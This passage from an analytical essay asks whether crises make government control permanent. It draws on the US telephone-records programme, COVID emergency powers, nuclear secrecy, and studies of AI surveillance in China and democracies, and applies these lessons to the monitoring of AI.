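Other tests give the theory more support. Henry and Olekalns (2010), in *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, found four sudden shifts in Britain's spending ratio since 1836, two of which coincided with major social upheavals. For the United States, Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori, in *Wars, Redistribution, and Civilian Federal Expenditures in the US*, found ratchets around the Second World War in spending on veterans and in transfers (payments to individuals, such as pensions). An earlier American study by Brian Goff also found that shocks to spending lasted. Durevall and Henrekson object that it tested only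 how long shocks persist, and that long-run growth would also require upward shocks to be larger or more common than downward ones.

Crises do seem to have raised spending permanently in some cases, but they explain only part of its growth. The number of officials is no better as evidence. The Independent Institute, a think tank that recently published a symposium on Higgs, reports that US federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024. The population more than doubled, so the number of federal employees per thousand residents fell from about 13 to 9.

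Spending is a poor measure of control, because doubling pensions raises it far more than opening everybody's letters would. Tracking particular state powers is a better way to learn whether crises lead to pervasive control.

### The aftermath of September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and fear of another attack killed more. Many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is much more dangerous. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths in the following 12 months, six times the number of passengers and crew who died on the four planes. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon put the eventual total as high as 2,300. These estimates are uncertain because about 42,000 people died on American roads every year, and 1,500 more is an increase of less than 4%. Another team found no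 national increase in driving, and attributed extra deaths in the Northeast to stress near the attack sites. But even the lower estimates suggest that an exaggerated fear can kill people without any government action.

Congress also acted quickly, passing the Patriot Act within seven weeks with only one senator voting against it. Section 215 of the Act let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The government later used it as the legal basis for collecting records of nearly every American's telephone calls. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting these records in late 2001 on the president's authority alone. A secret court first approved the programme under Section 215 in May 2006, more than four years later.

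The records included who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Before analysts could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. Analysts could then follow its contacts for three steps. If every phone had been in touch with 100 others and none of the contacts overlapped, a single suspect would lead to 100 phones at the first step, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third.

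In June 2013 *The Guardian* revealed the programme using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with access to classified files, then reviewed the programme and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect. He wasn't planning an attack, and the FBI might well have found him anyway.

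The board also concluded that the programme was illegal, although two of its five members disagreed. The law covered records "relevant" to an investigation, and a database of everyone's calls could be relevant only if the word had no limits. The law also allowed only the FBI, not the NSA, to collect the records. But the board saw no evidence that anyone had used them to harass or blackmail people. Most of the rule breaches it knew of were accidents in a very complicated system.

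Two standard safeguards had failed. The first was Section 215's expiry date, which Congress postponed twice while the programme was running. An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a power, but they can't do this properly, and voters can't press them to, if the government keeps its use of the power secret. The second was the oversight board, which had no members between January 2008 and August 2012. Its chairman took office a week before Snowden's documents appeared. Judges and some members of Congress had known about the programme for years, but it took a leak by one contractor to start the debate that ended it, and an agency staffed by AI agents might have no one who would leak.

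Reform took another two years. In May 2015 an appeals court held that Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA FREEDOM Act Reinstates Expired USA PATRIOT Act Provisions*. The Department of Justice explains that the USA FREEDOM Act, which Congress passed on 2 June, banned bulk collection under Section 215. From 29 November, the telephone companies kept the records and the NSA needed a court order to obtain them.

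Collection remained large after the reform. Adam Klein, a later chairman of the oversight board, told the Senate that 14 orders had brought in 434 million records in one year, an average of 31 million per order. He also said that the NSA found errors in the data, decided in 2018 to delete everything it had collected under the new law, and later gave up the programme. Section 215's expanded powers expired in March 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, but remained available for investigations already under way.

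Section 702, a separate power dating from 2008, proved more durable. It lets the government collect the content of foreigners' calls and emails, including those with Americans. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported in June that it was about to lapse because Congress had failed to act, and that people disagreed about what a lapse would mean in practice. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found a month later that lawmakers seemed in no hurry to renew it.

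The history of the telephone programme supports both sides. A democracy secretly monitored nearly all its citizens for more than a decade and gained almost nothing from it. But it eventually stopped, without a revolution or a change of regime. The programme's uselessness probably made it easier to end. If it had prevented one large attack, its supporters would have had a much better answer to Snowden.

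### Epidemics

Of past crises, COVID-19 is the closest to a controlled experiment, because almost every government faced the same threat within a few months. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law counted emergency declarations in 112 countries and measures affecting public assembly in 156, freedom of expression in 62 and privacy in 61. For a few weeks in spring 2020, many democracies controlled people's daily movements more tightly than they had in either world war.

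Most of these controls ended. By the end of 2022 few countries still ordered anyone to stay at home. Ten European states had formally suspended some of their obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights, and all ten suspensions are over. Britain's Coronavirus Act gave most of its emergency powers a two-year limit, and the government let them expire in March 2022.

Whether a government abused its powers depended a lot on how democratic it already was. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which measures democracy around the world, tracked violations such as discriminatory measures, emergency powers without time limits and restrictions on the media. In 2020, nine democracies committed major violations and 23 committed moderate ones, while 55 autocracies committed major or moderate violations. V-Dem found no sign that the violations reduced deaths.

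Hungary is the clearest example of a government that kept its emergency powers. Its case shows that a law that expires with an epidemic gives little protection if the government can declare another emergency. In March 2020 parliament let the government rule by decree with no end date. Parliament ended that arrangement in June after international criticism, but also made a new kind of health emergency easier to declare. In May 2022, as the pandemic emergency was about to expire, the ruling party amended the constitution to allow rule by decree during a war in a neighbouring country. The government declared a new emergency over the war in Ukraine, and parliament was still extending that emergency in 2025.

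Thailand kept its emergency decree in force from March 2020 to September 2022, and the authorities charged more than 1,400 people under it for taking part in protests. In China, everyone needed a green health code on their phone to travel or enter public buildings. In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou turned the codes of 1,317 bank customers red, although they weren't ill. Many had been planning to protest because rural banks had frozen their savings. The health code controlled nearly everyone and took effect immediately, and officials had found a political use for it within about two years. But after a public outcry, the authorities punished five officials, and that December China abandoned the code's travel checks along with the rest of its COVID policy.

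Even a well-run democracy can struggle to limit data to one purpose. Singapore's government promised to use its TraceTogether app only to trace infections. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could also obtain the data and had done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police access to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime. Many other countries used a system from Apple and Google that stored contacts on people's own phones, so the police had no central database to request. This protected people better than a promise, because a later government would have had to build a new system to get around it.

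The pandemic also left some governments with less power than before. By 2023, at least 30 American states had passed laws limiting the authority of public health officials, according to a *Washington Post* analysis. Higgs's theory would predict the opposite. His explanation that governments hide the costs of their commands didn't apply, because people had experienced the costs of lockdown directly. People who have accepted strong measures once may also be less willing to accept them again.

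### The nuclear police state that never came

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for irreversible harm. To prevent that harm, governments built some of the strictest controls in peacetime history, but aimed most of them at a few materials and the people who handled those materials.

The most ambitious plan came in March 1946 from a committee under the American diplomat Dean Acheson and a panel chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company. Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of the ideas. The two groups concluded that international inspection wouldn't work if each country ran its own nuclear industry. The same plants could make fuel for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors would have to follow everyone's work closely and guess at their intentions.

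The Acheson-Lilienthal plan divided activities into safe and dangerous ones. An international authority would own the uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could use small research reactors and medical isotopes under licence. Inspectors would no longer have to judge why a government was enriching uranium, because any enrichment by a government would break the rules. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have warning and plants of their own.

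The plan failed for political reasons. The financier Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the United Nations, added swift punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and was already working on its own bomb. But the plan's main idea has proved useful. If an activity has no innocent private use, the authorities can ban it without monitoring people's motives.

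At home, the United States controlled nuclear technology through government ownership and secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on material that could fuel a bomb. It also created a category called "restricted data", which covered almost everything about making nuclear weapons or their fuel. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen who had never worked for the government, unless officials released it. Anyone who passed it on to harm the country could face the death penalty. The FBI investigated everyone who needed access.

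The secrecy rule legally applied to everyone, but it mainly affected people with security clearances. Oppenheimer lost his in 1954, after the FBI had spent years tapping his telephone and following him. Officials rarely enforced the rule against people without clearances, and had little success when they tried. In 1979 the government obtained a court order that stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

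The difficulty of making bomb material, rather than secrecy, probably kept bombs out of private hands. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and within about three years they had a credible design. They could not have built it at home because, unlike the easy nukes in Bostrom's thought experiment, it needed material that only large industrial plants can make.

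In the 1970s some people expected this protection to disappear. The US Atomic Energy Commission forecast about 1,000 American reactors by the year 2000. Many would be breeders, which produce more plutonium than they use, and lorries would carry the plutonium between factories. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. If a plant processed ten tonnes of plutonium a year and could account for 99% of it, 100 kilograms would be unaccounted for, enough for 12 bombs.

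In *Policing Plutonium* (1975), the American lawyer Russell Ayres examined how guarding plutonium could affect civil liberties. He argued that governments would have to vet large numbers of workers and watch anyone who might steal plutonium, including political groups. If some were stolen, the police would want to search whole neighbourhoods without warrants, and courts would find it very hard to refuse. Ayres thought plutonium gave governments a rational argument for watching civilians, and that this made it more dangerous to liberty than an irrational argument would be.

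The writer Robert Jungk went further in *The Nuclear State* (1977), first published in German as *Der Atomstaat*. He argued that nuclear technology couldn't tolerate human error or dissent, and would lead democracies towards authoritarian rule. He had a recent example in Klaus Traube, a manager at a company building a breeder reactor. West Germany's domestic intelligence service, which suspected Traube of links to terrorists, broke into his home in 1976 and planted a microphone. Traube was innocent, but he lost his job. The scandal contributed to the interior minister's resignation in 1978.

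Jungk's reasoning was similar to the danger-first argument about AI. It was sensible, but it turned out to be wrong about the general public.

The main reason is that the plutonium economy mostly never developed. In 2000 the United States had 104 reactors, about a tenth of the forecast. President Carter indefinitely postponed commercial plutonium recycling in 1977, partly because he feared the spread of weapons. West Germany finished its breeder reactor at Kalkar but never started it. Ayres and Jungk predicted what a large plutonium industry would lead to, so its absence doesn't refute them. Their warnings may even have helped prevent that industry.

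Britain and France are a better test because they did separate plutonium on a large scale. In 1976 Britain gave its nuclear police the right to carry guns and to pursue thieves off site. Both countries vet nuclear workers and keep the details of transports secret, and their police and intelligence services have also watched anti-nuclear protesters. But neither country began watching its whole population to protect plutonium. Guarding a few sites was cheaper and more effective, and radiation detectors could help find material that went missing.

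Nuclear weapons still concentrated power in another way. An American president can order a nuclear strike without the consent of Congress, the courts or the cabinet, and no president has given up this power over everyone else's survival. Nuclear weapons are therefore an example of concentrated power without pervasive control, which the concentration-first account tends to leave out.

### Crises that gave people more power

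Mass war has sometimes made governments more answerable to their people. Britain's Representation of the People Act of 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30, which increased the electorate from under 8 million to over 21 million. Politicians found it hard to justify denying the vote to men who had fought in the trenches or women who had made their shells. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting Americans as young as 18 to fight in Vietnam.

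War wasn't the only reason women gained the vote. Campaigners had been demanding it for decades, and neutral Sweden introduced it at about the same time as Britain. The British act also took the vote away from conscientious objectors for five years, so it was partly a reward for service. But Switzerland, which fought in neither world war, didn't let women vote in national elections until 1971. The comparison supports the argument that rulers make concessions to people they need. They might not make those concessions if autonomous weapons did the fighting.

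People have also forced governments to give up powers that had become routine. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939 for conscription, rationing and national security. Thirty-nine government agencies were using the records by 1950, and police officers routinely asked for cards. That December a policeman stopped Clarence Willcock for speeding and demanded his card. Willcock refused and was convicted. The judges who heard his appeal upheld the conviction but criticised the police for using a wartime power in this way. The government abolished the cards in February 1952, nearly seven years after the war.

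After Americans learned in the 1970s that intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights leaders and anti-war protesters, Congress created the court that later approved the telephone programme. The court eventually gave legal cover to a new abuse, but for its first quarter-century it dealt with requests about specific people, which was much better than letting presidents order wiretaps on their own authority.

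### What made control last

Ten years is a useful interval for comparing these cases, because it is long enough for the first panic to fade.

| Threat | Measure | Who was controlled | What remained ten years on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | British identity cards, 1939 | Everyone in Britain | All of it, until 1952 |
| Second World War | Income tax deducted from British wages, 1944 | Most employees | All of it, and it is still in use |
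| Atomic bomb | US ownership of bomb material and secrecy, 1946 | Mainly cleared staff | Secrecy and clearances, though private firms could own reactors from 1954 |
| Theft of plutonium | Armed nuclear police in Britain, 1976 | Nuclear workers and anyone near the sites | All of it, without the mass surveillance that Ayres and Jungk feared |
| Terrorism | US bulk telephone records, 2001 | Nearly everyone who used a phone | All of it, in secret, until 2015 |
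| COVID-19 | Stay-at-home orders, 2020 | Nearly everyone in many countries | Almost nothing after six years |
| COVID-19 | Rule by decree in Hungary, 2020 | Everyone in Hungary | Still in use after five years, with war as the reason |

How long emergency controls last seems to depend much more on whether people can feel them than on the size of the danger. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and the strictest controls lasted two or three years. Terrorism killed far fewer Americans, but the telephone programme lasted 14 years. People under lockdown knew what they were giving up and wanted the restrictions to end. Most subjects of the telephone programme didn't know it existed, and it took no time or money from them that they could notice.

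Control also lasts longer when officials find other uses for it. Identity cards survived the war because dozens of agencies had come to rely on them, and income tax survived because governments always need money. A stay-at-home order has few uses beyond slowing an epidemic. Controls also last longer when nobody can say when the threat is over. A war ends with a surrender and an epidemic ends when the hospitals empty, but terrorism has no clear end that a government can announce.

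Most of these features are worrying in the case of AI. Monitoring what people do with AI models would be more like collecting telephone records than like a lockdown, because it could run in the background without disrupting users much. Police, tax inspectors and immigration officers would all find the results useful. The danger would have no clear end, since a model that nobody has misused so far could still help somebody build a weapon next year. If there were no attack, officials could always credit the monitoring. In 2001 the NSA had too few analysts to look into everyone's calls, but with AI it might not need analysts to do that.

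A ban that people noticed in their daily lives would be harder to sustain. If a government told its citizens to hand in their gaming computers or stop using AI at work, it would probably face the same resistance that lockdowns did. Hammond's "X-ray glasses" example supports this, because a rule against a popular product creates millions of opponents. This suggests that restrictions are most likely to become permanent when the public hardly notices them, whether or not they work.

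The nuclear case is more encouraging, but it applies only partly to AI. Training the strongest models takes huge data centres, which are about as hard to hide as a uranium enrichment plant, and their staff are few enough to vet. But anyone can copy a finished model's parameters in a few hours and send them abroad, which has no equivalent for plutonium. In that respect, an open-weight model is more like the bomb designs that the 1946 law tried to keep secret. Those designs leaked, but the world stayed safe from home-made bombs because enriched uranium and plutonium were still so hard to get.

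## What AI surveillance has done so far

For most of history, watching someone closely has taken another person's time. The legal scholar Gregory Brazeal, cited in Schneier (2026), names the high cost of human labour as one limit on how much of the public a state could watch. AI has removed most of that cost for some kinds of monitoring. The best evidence on how much control governments gain as a result comes from China.

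### The price of listening to everyone

In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports a historian's count of around 189,000 informers that year, 15,000 more than earlier estimates. East Germany had 16 million people, so there was about one Stasi employee or informer for every 57 of them.

Even this was far too few to follow everyone's conversations. Suppose each person spends half an hour a day on the phone and sends or receives 3,000 words of messages and email. An officer who listened to the calls and read the rest at 250 words a minute would need 42 minutes per person, and could cover about 11 people in an eight-hour day. Monitoring the whole country would have taken 1.4 million officers. At $40,000 a year each, they would cost about $3,500 a year per person monitored.

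The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, gives two prices that can be used to estimate what the same work would cost with AI. The technologist Simon Willison calculated in December 2024 that a Google model could analyse all 68,000 of his photos for $1.68, and having a model analyse video costs roughly 10 cents an hour. Willison assumed a price of $0.0375 per million tokens the model reads and $0.15 per million it writes. A token is about three-quarters of a word, and half an hour of talk is about 4,500 words, so each person would produce around 10,000 tokens a day.

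| Work for one person for a year | Amount | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the calls | 182.5 hours | $0.10 an hour | $18.25 |
| Search all calls and messages ten times | 36.5 million tokens | $0.0375 per million | $1.37 |
| Write a 300-word summary every day | 146,000 tokens | $0.15 per million | $0.02 |
| Total | | | $19.64 |

The estimate in the first row uses the price for video, so it is probably too high for sound. A government that monitored everyone would also need to transcribe each call only once, rather than once for each person on it, which lowers the cost to around $10 per person a year. For 340 million Americans that is $3.4 billion a year, or about 3% of what the United States spends on intelligence. A model 100 times as expensive would add about $14 per person each time it read everything. The ruler in the earlier example, who had 50 million subjects and valued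 staying in power at $200 billion, would break even at $10 per person if monitoring lowered the yearly chance of overthrow by 0.25 percentage points.

These figures leave out the cost of collecting the data, which may be high if people encrypt their messages, and the cost of acting on it. If the software flagged one East German in 10,000 each day, someone would have to investigate 1,600 people a day.

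AI reduces the work of reading conversations, which widens what a government can search for. Schneier on Security's *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) points out that stored data already let investigators search backwards in time, for example for every red car that used a certain road last month. AI lets them do the same with the content of conversations, such as by sorting millions of them by topic. An early example comes from American prisons, where prisoners can't choose their phone company. According to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*, the telecoms company Securus built one model from seven years of calls in Texas prisons and is testing another that flags talk of possible crimes for human agents.

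### Facial recognition and protest in China

The strongest evidence that AI helps a government keep control comes from research on facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses data on 9,267 episodes of unrest there between 2014 and 2020, ranging from street protests to threats of a boycott, which the GDELT database extracted automatically from news reports. The researchers also searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms, and found 28,023 by police and other security agencies. One police department in Heilongjiang province had ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. Because each contract names the buyer, the researchers could compare unrest and purchases in the same prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) from one quarter to the next.

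Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation (a measure of normal variation) higher, security agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter, as well as more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the recruits worked at desks.

This doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases, since a fast-growing city might have more of both. To test whether it did, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. On a day when people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm in one city may affect whether people protest there too, and the police can't influence where storms occur. A statistical procedure picked the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest. Unrest predicted in this way raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.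 That estimate may be too high, because the procedure divides the data at random and the median result over 100 different divisions was 0.24, smaller but still positive.

The researchers also used the weather to test whether the AI worked. If it did, weather that favours unrest should lead to less unrest where the police already had more AI. They found that one standard deviation more AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. For example, if the weather would otherwise have added eight incidents in a prefecture, it would have added six with the extra AI. AI and cameras together cut the effect by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

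A quarter is the central estimate, but the data are consistent with anything from almost nothing to about a half. The amount of AI a police force owns, unlike the weather, is not a matter of luck, so another policy that came with the AI might explain some of the effect. Beraja and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no similar effect, nor did a history of unrest, and allowing for police recruitment hardly changed the result. It is harder to rule out that police with good AI break up protests before journalists hear of them, which would reduce reports of protests more than it reduced discontent.

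The contracts also helped the firms. In the two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products, or 49% more, than it otherwise would have. Around half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These firms also became three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large increase given that only about 1% of them had exported anything. Government spending on repression in China therefore seems to have funded some of the research behind products that other governments can now buy.

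In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues don't conclude that China is stable mainly because of AI, and people there still protest. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* describes a large gap between the technology's promised and observed effects. That is compatible with *AI-tocracy*, since police who prevent a quarter of the extra protests still have to deal with the rest.

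### Arrests in place of welfare

Oman's rulers built schools and clinics partly because they feared a revolt. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) argues that a ruler who can't distinguish committed opponents from people with mild complaints has to keep everyone fairly content, with services that nobody can be shut out of. Once the ruler can identify the committed opponents, the government can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

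Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system proposed in 1998. It connected population records to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing to complain about local officials, the local police received an alert and could send someone to stop the journey. Areas finished the system at different times, so Xu could compare them before and after they had it.

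After 2005, counties in the 40 or so prefectures that had finished the first phase spent 11.6% more on public security than other counties by one method, and 3.6% more by a stricter one. Some of that may be the cost of running the system, so the figures for political prisoners are more informative. In a later phase, which added street cameras, counties with the cameras imprisoned about 95 more activists a year per thousand counties than those without. The average was 130 per thousand. Spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase system, and Xu found no clear effect on education spending.

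By 2017 the difference in the number of prisoners had disappeared. The police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or the dissidents may have learned to hide, and Xu can't tell which from the data. The prisoner counts come from a US congressional commission, which can list only the cases it hears about. Still, the results support the argument that rulers treat people less generously when they have less reason to fear them. The tools were mostly databases and cameras, with little of what people now call AI.

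China has come closest to pervasive control in the Xinjiang region. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, describes checkpoints where cameras match the faces of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, to photos that police took at compulsory "health checks". The system registers when they reach the edge of their neighbourhood, and some of them must install an app that alerts the police to Quran verses on their phones. According to a leaked police bulletin, in one week of June 2017 the region's data platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706 as criminals.

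In Xinjiang, software selected people for detention, but detaining them still took a very large police force. The region, with a population of about 24 million, advertised roughly 90,000 security jobs in the year to summer 2017, almost as many as the Stasi had staff.

### What people stop reading

Surveillance can also control people the police never contact, if those people start to avoid anything that might look suspicious. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because people who censor themselves leave little trace.

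In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jon Penney tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from the start of 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising until June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures, including the telephone records programme, became public. They then dropped suddenly by 20% to 30%, depending on the method, and kept falling. Views of comparison articles didn't follow the same pattern.

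These readers avoided encyclopedia articles they had a legal right to read. But public interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, the sample was only 48 articles, and most readers carried on as before.

In 2026 Schneier and Penney argued in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (Schneier on Security) that AI will make chilling effects much stronger. They name four things that make people cautious: surveillance, personalised treatment, uncertainty and authority. The effects add up, and AI can combine all four. They give the example of Lao Duan, a Chinese man who couldn't repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at a junction, and a billboard displayed his face, name and ID number with a message that he was untrustworthy.

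They worry most that perfect enforcement could keep moral views from changing. Same-sex relationships and cannabis became acceptable in many places only because people broke the law for decades and others saw that little harm came of it. If the first generation of lawbreakers had been stopped, the public might never have changed its mind.

This is a good argument about near-total surveillance, but partial surveillance has been less effective. The FBI spied on American gay rights groups in the 1950s and 1960s, and the movement grew anyway. People may also get used to being watched. Chen and Zhan's *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (2025) argues that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect fades as they learn what they can get away with. Penney's readers, by contrast, were still staying away a year later. Perhaps fear lasts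 longer when people never find out whether anyone is watching, as with the NSA, than when they can jump a queue in front of a camera and see that nothing happens.

### Student visas

Democracies use similar tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six AI systems, including American number-plate readers, British police vans with facial recognition, a Dutch welfare system and the Xinjiang platform. It found the same weaknesses in democracies and autocracies. For example, governments reused administrative records for policing, and staff who were supposed to check the software's output often didn't. Six systems are too few to show how common these weaknesses are.

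The American "Catch and Revoke" programme, which was to use AI to review student visa holders' social media, is better documented than most because it led to a trial. In July 2025 an immigration official testified that analysts had checked about 5,000 names, most from Canary Mission, a private website that lists pro-Palestinian activists, and had written reports on 100 to 200 people. People rather than AI therefore seem to have done much of the work described in court. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government's policy of arresting and deporting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment. In January 2026 he limited the remedy mainly to members of the two academic associations that had sued.

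Since June 2025, the government has made such reviews easier by telling student visa applicants to set their social media profiles to public. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists objects to this use of AI even if the software is accurate, because an accurate prediction shows only how people in the same category tend to behave. A student who reposts a slogan to criticise it may end up in the same category as one who supports it.

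A separate check of student records shows that a small staff can put thousands of people at risk even without AI. In spring 2025, between 10 and 20 immigration staff used ordinary database matching to run about 1.3 million foreign students' names through an FBI database, and got some 6,400 matches. The government then cancelled the records that thousands of students needed to stay in the country legally, in some cases over a traffic offence or a charge that prosecutors had dropped. It took a great many lawyers and judges to undo this. Students sued across the country, many judges sided with them, and the government restored the records within weeks.

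### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense had a dispute over how the military could use Claude. The department wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that it was illegal.

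Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) notes that if mass surveillance is already unlawful, a contract limited to lawful purposes excludes it, so it is odd that either side would fight over an exception for it.

Since 2018, American police have generally needed a warrant to make a phone company hand over someone's location history. But government agencies also buy location records from commercial brokers, and have argued that they don't need a warrant to do so. Just Security warns that language models on the Pentagon's classified networks could turn such data into a powerful means of watching Americans. According to reporting in *The Atlantic*, which Yank-Jacobs (2026) cites, the Pentagon wanted Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and Google searches. An advisory report that US intelligence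 released in 2023 noted that the government could never have forced everyone to carry a tracking device, but that smartphones had achieved much the same thing.

Anthropic refused to drop the exceptions. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (Nazzaro, 2026) reported that the company had lost its contract and was fighting the designation in court. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. The Defense Department had made a second designation under a different law, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend it while the case continued.

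OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. After criticism, it added a term prohibiting deliberate monitoring of Americans, including with purchased data. Because the term covers only deliberate monitoring, an analyst could still collect a great deal about Americans while looking for someone else. In Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), Barak, who works at OpenAI, welcomes the scrutiny of the deal because secrecy makes abuse in classified work much harder to detect.

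Nobody has produced evidence that the Pentagon used Claude to monitor Americans in bulk. The dispute is better evidence about safeguards than about surveillance. Anthropic's refusal brought the issue to public attention, but it couldn't keep the technology from the government because a competitor was ready to supply it. A law on purchased data, by contrast, would apply to every supplier.

### Bad data and nervous officials

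*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) makes the best case that AI surveillance is weaker than it looks. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people, who may turn against the government, and if it is high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian think China swings between these errors, as when it enforced COVID rules rigidly for nearly three years and then dropped most of them within weeks of nationwide protests.

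Opponents are also rare, so false alarms far outnumber real threats. If one person in 10,000 is a threat and the software is right 99% of the time, in a city of a million it would catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag 9,999 innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can change this.

That is true of a single test, but a second check that was also 99% accurate and made its mistakes independently would leave 98 real threats and only 100 innocent people. Human detectives have always worked this way, but using them to investigate 10,000 people in one city was too expensive. AI agents may make it affordable. The second check must use different information, though, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

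The threshold is also a dilemma only if false alarms hurt the ruler. In Xinjiang the authorities interned almost two-thirds of the people their software flagged in that week of 2017, and they don't seem to have worried much about how many were harmless. The argument is more convincing when applied to a majority population whose anger the government fears.

Dishonest data is a deeper problem. Local officials in a dictatorship report what their superiors want to see. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect them to suppress alerts when the leadership wants calm and to exaggerate threats when it wants vigilance, while companies selling the software overstate how well it works. The Stasi's leaders also received distorted reports, but they knew that people had written them. A risk score with two decimal places looks objective, so a ruler may trust it too much.

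Citizens also distort the data when they publicly support a government they privately dislike, which the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification." The political scientist Eddie Yang used Chinese censorship data to test how this affects AI. He found that models trained on data from more heavily censored environments were less accurate at censorship, and that they did worst in crises, when people suddenly said what they thought. More data from the same source didn't easily solve the problem, but data from freer countries helped.

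A surveillance system may work well in ordinary times but fail to protect a ruler in a crisis. Iran's authorities installed AI cameras to catch women without a hijab, but many women continued to defy the rule. The cameras also did not prevent an enormous uprising in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence, with a death toll that may have passed 30,000. Iran is evidence that surveillance can fail to prevent a revolt, and that a government with poor information can still survive one.

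### From cameras to agents

Most of these measurements are old by the standards of AI. Penney's data end in 2014, Xu's in 2017, and Beraja and colleagues' in 2020. Nobody has yet published a comparable study of a government that uses language models or AI agents to monitor a whole population, so any forecast has to separate the findings that depend on the old technology from those that don't.

*AI-tocracy* studied facial recognition, which is most useful when the police already have a suspect and want to find him. AI agents can also help identify suspects, because they can read what people write, connect it to other records and follow up on anything odd. In early 2026, researchers including Simon Lermen and Daniel Paleka used language models to identify the people behind pseudonymous online accounts. In their best result, they identified 68% of the people they were looking for, and 90% of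 their identifications were correct. The best older method found almost nobody. Someone who has criticised the government under a false name for ten years can't take those posts back, so they could still be used to identify him. Agents would therefore probably suppress more dissent than cameras did, but nobody can say how much more, especially since protesters will have agents too.

Newer surveillance AI will probably still depend on data. Facial recognition did more when police had also bought good cameras, and even an excellent AI agent can't read messages the government can't obtain. Rules on buying, combining and keeping personal data may therefore limit surveillance more than the quality of the models does. The motive for buying surveillance AI will also last. Chinese police bought it after unrest because they expected it to help, and they will very likely want something better.

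AI agents might partly solve the problem of dishonest officials. A central government could have them read citizens' complaints directly, or check a governor's favorable reports against hospital admissions and electricity use. They would be less help with people who have learned never to put an opinion in writing. Someone also has to tell the ruler what the agents found, and if the ruler punishes bad news, the staff who run the agents have good reason to adjust the settings to produce more favorable findings.

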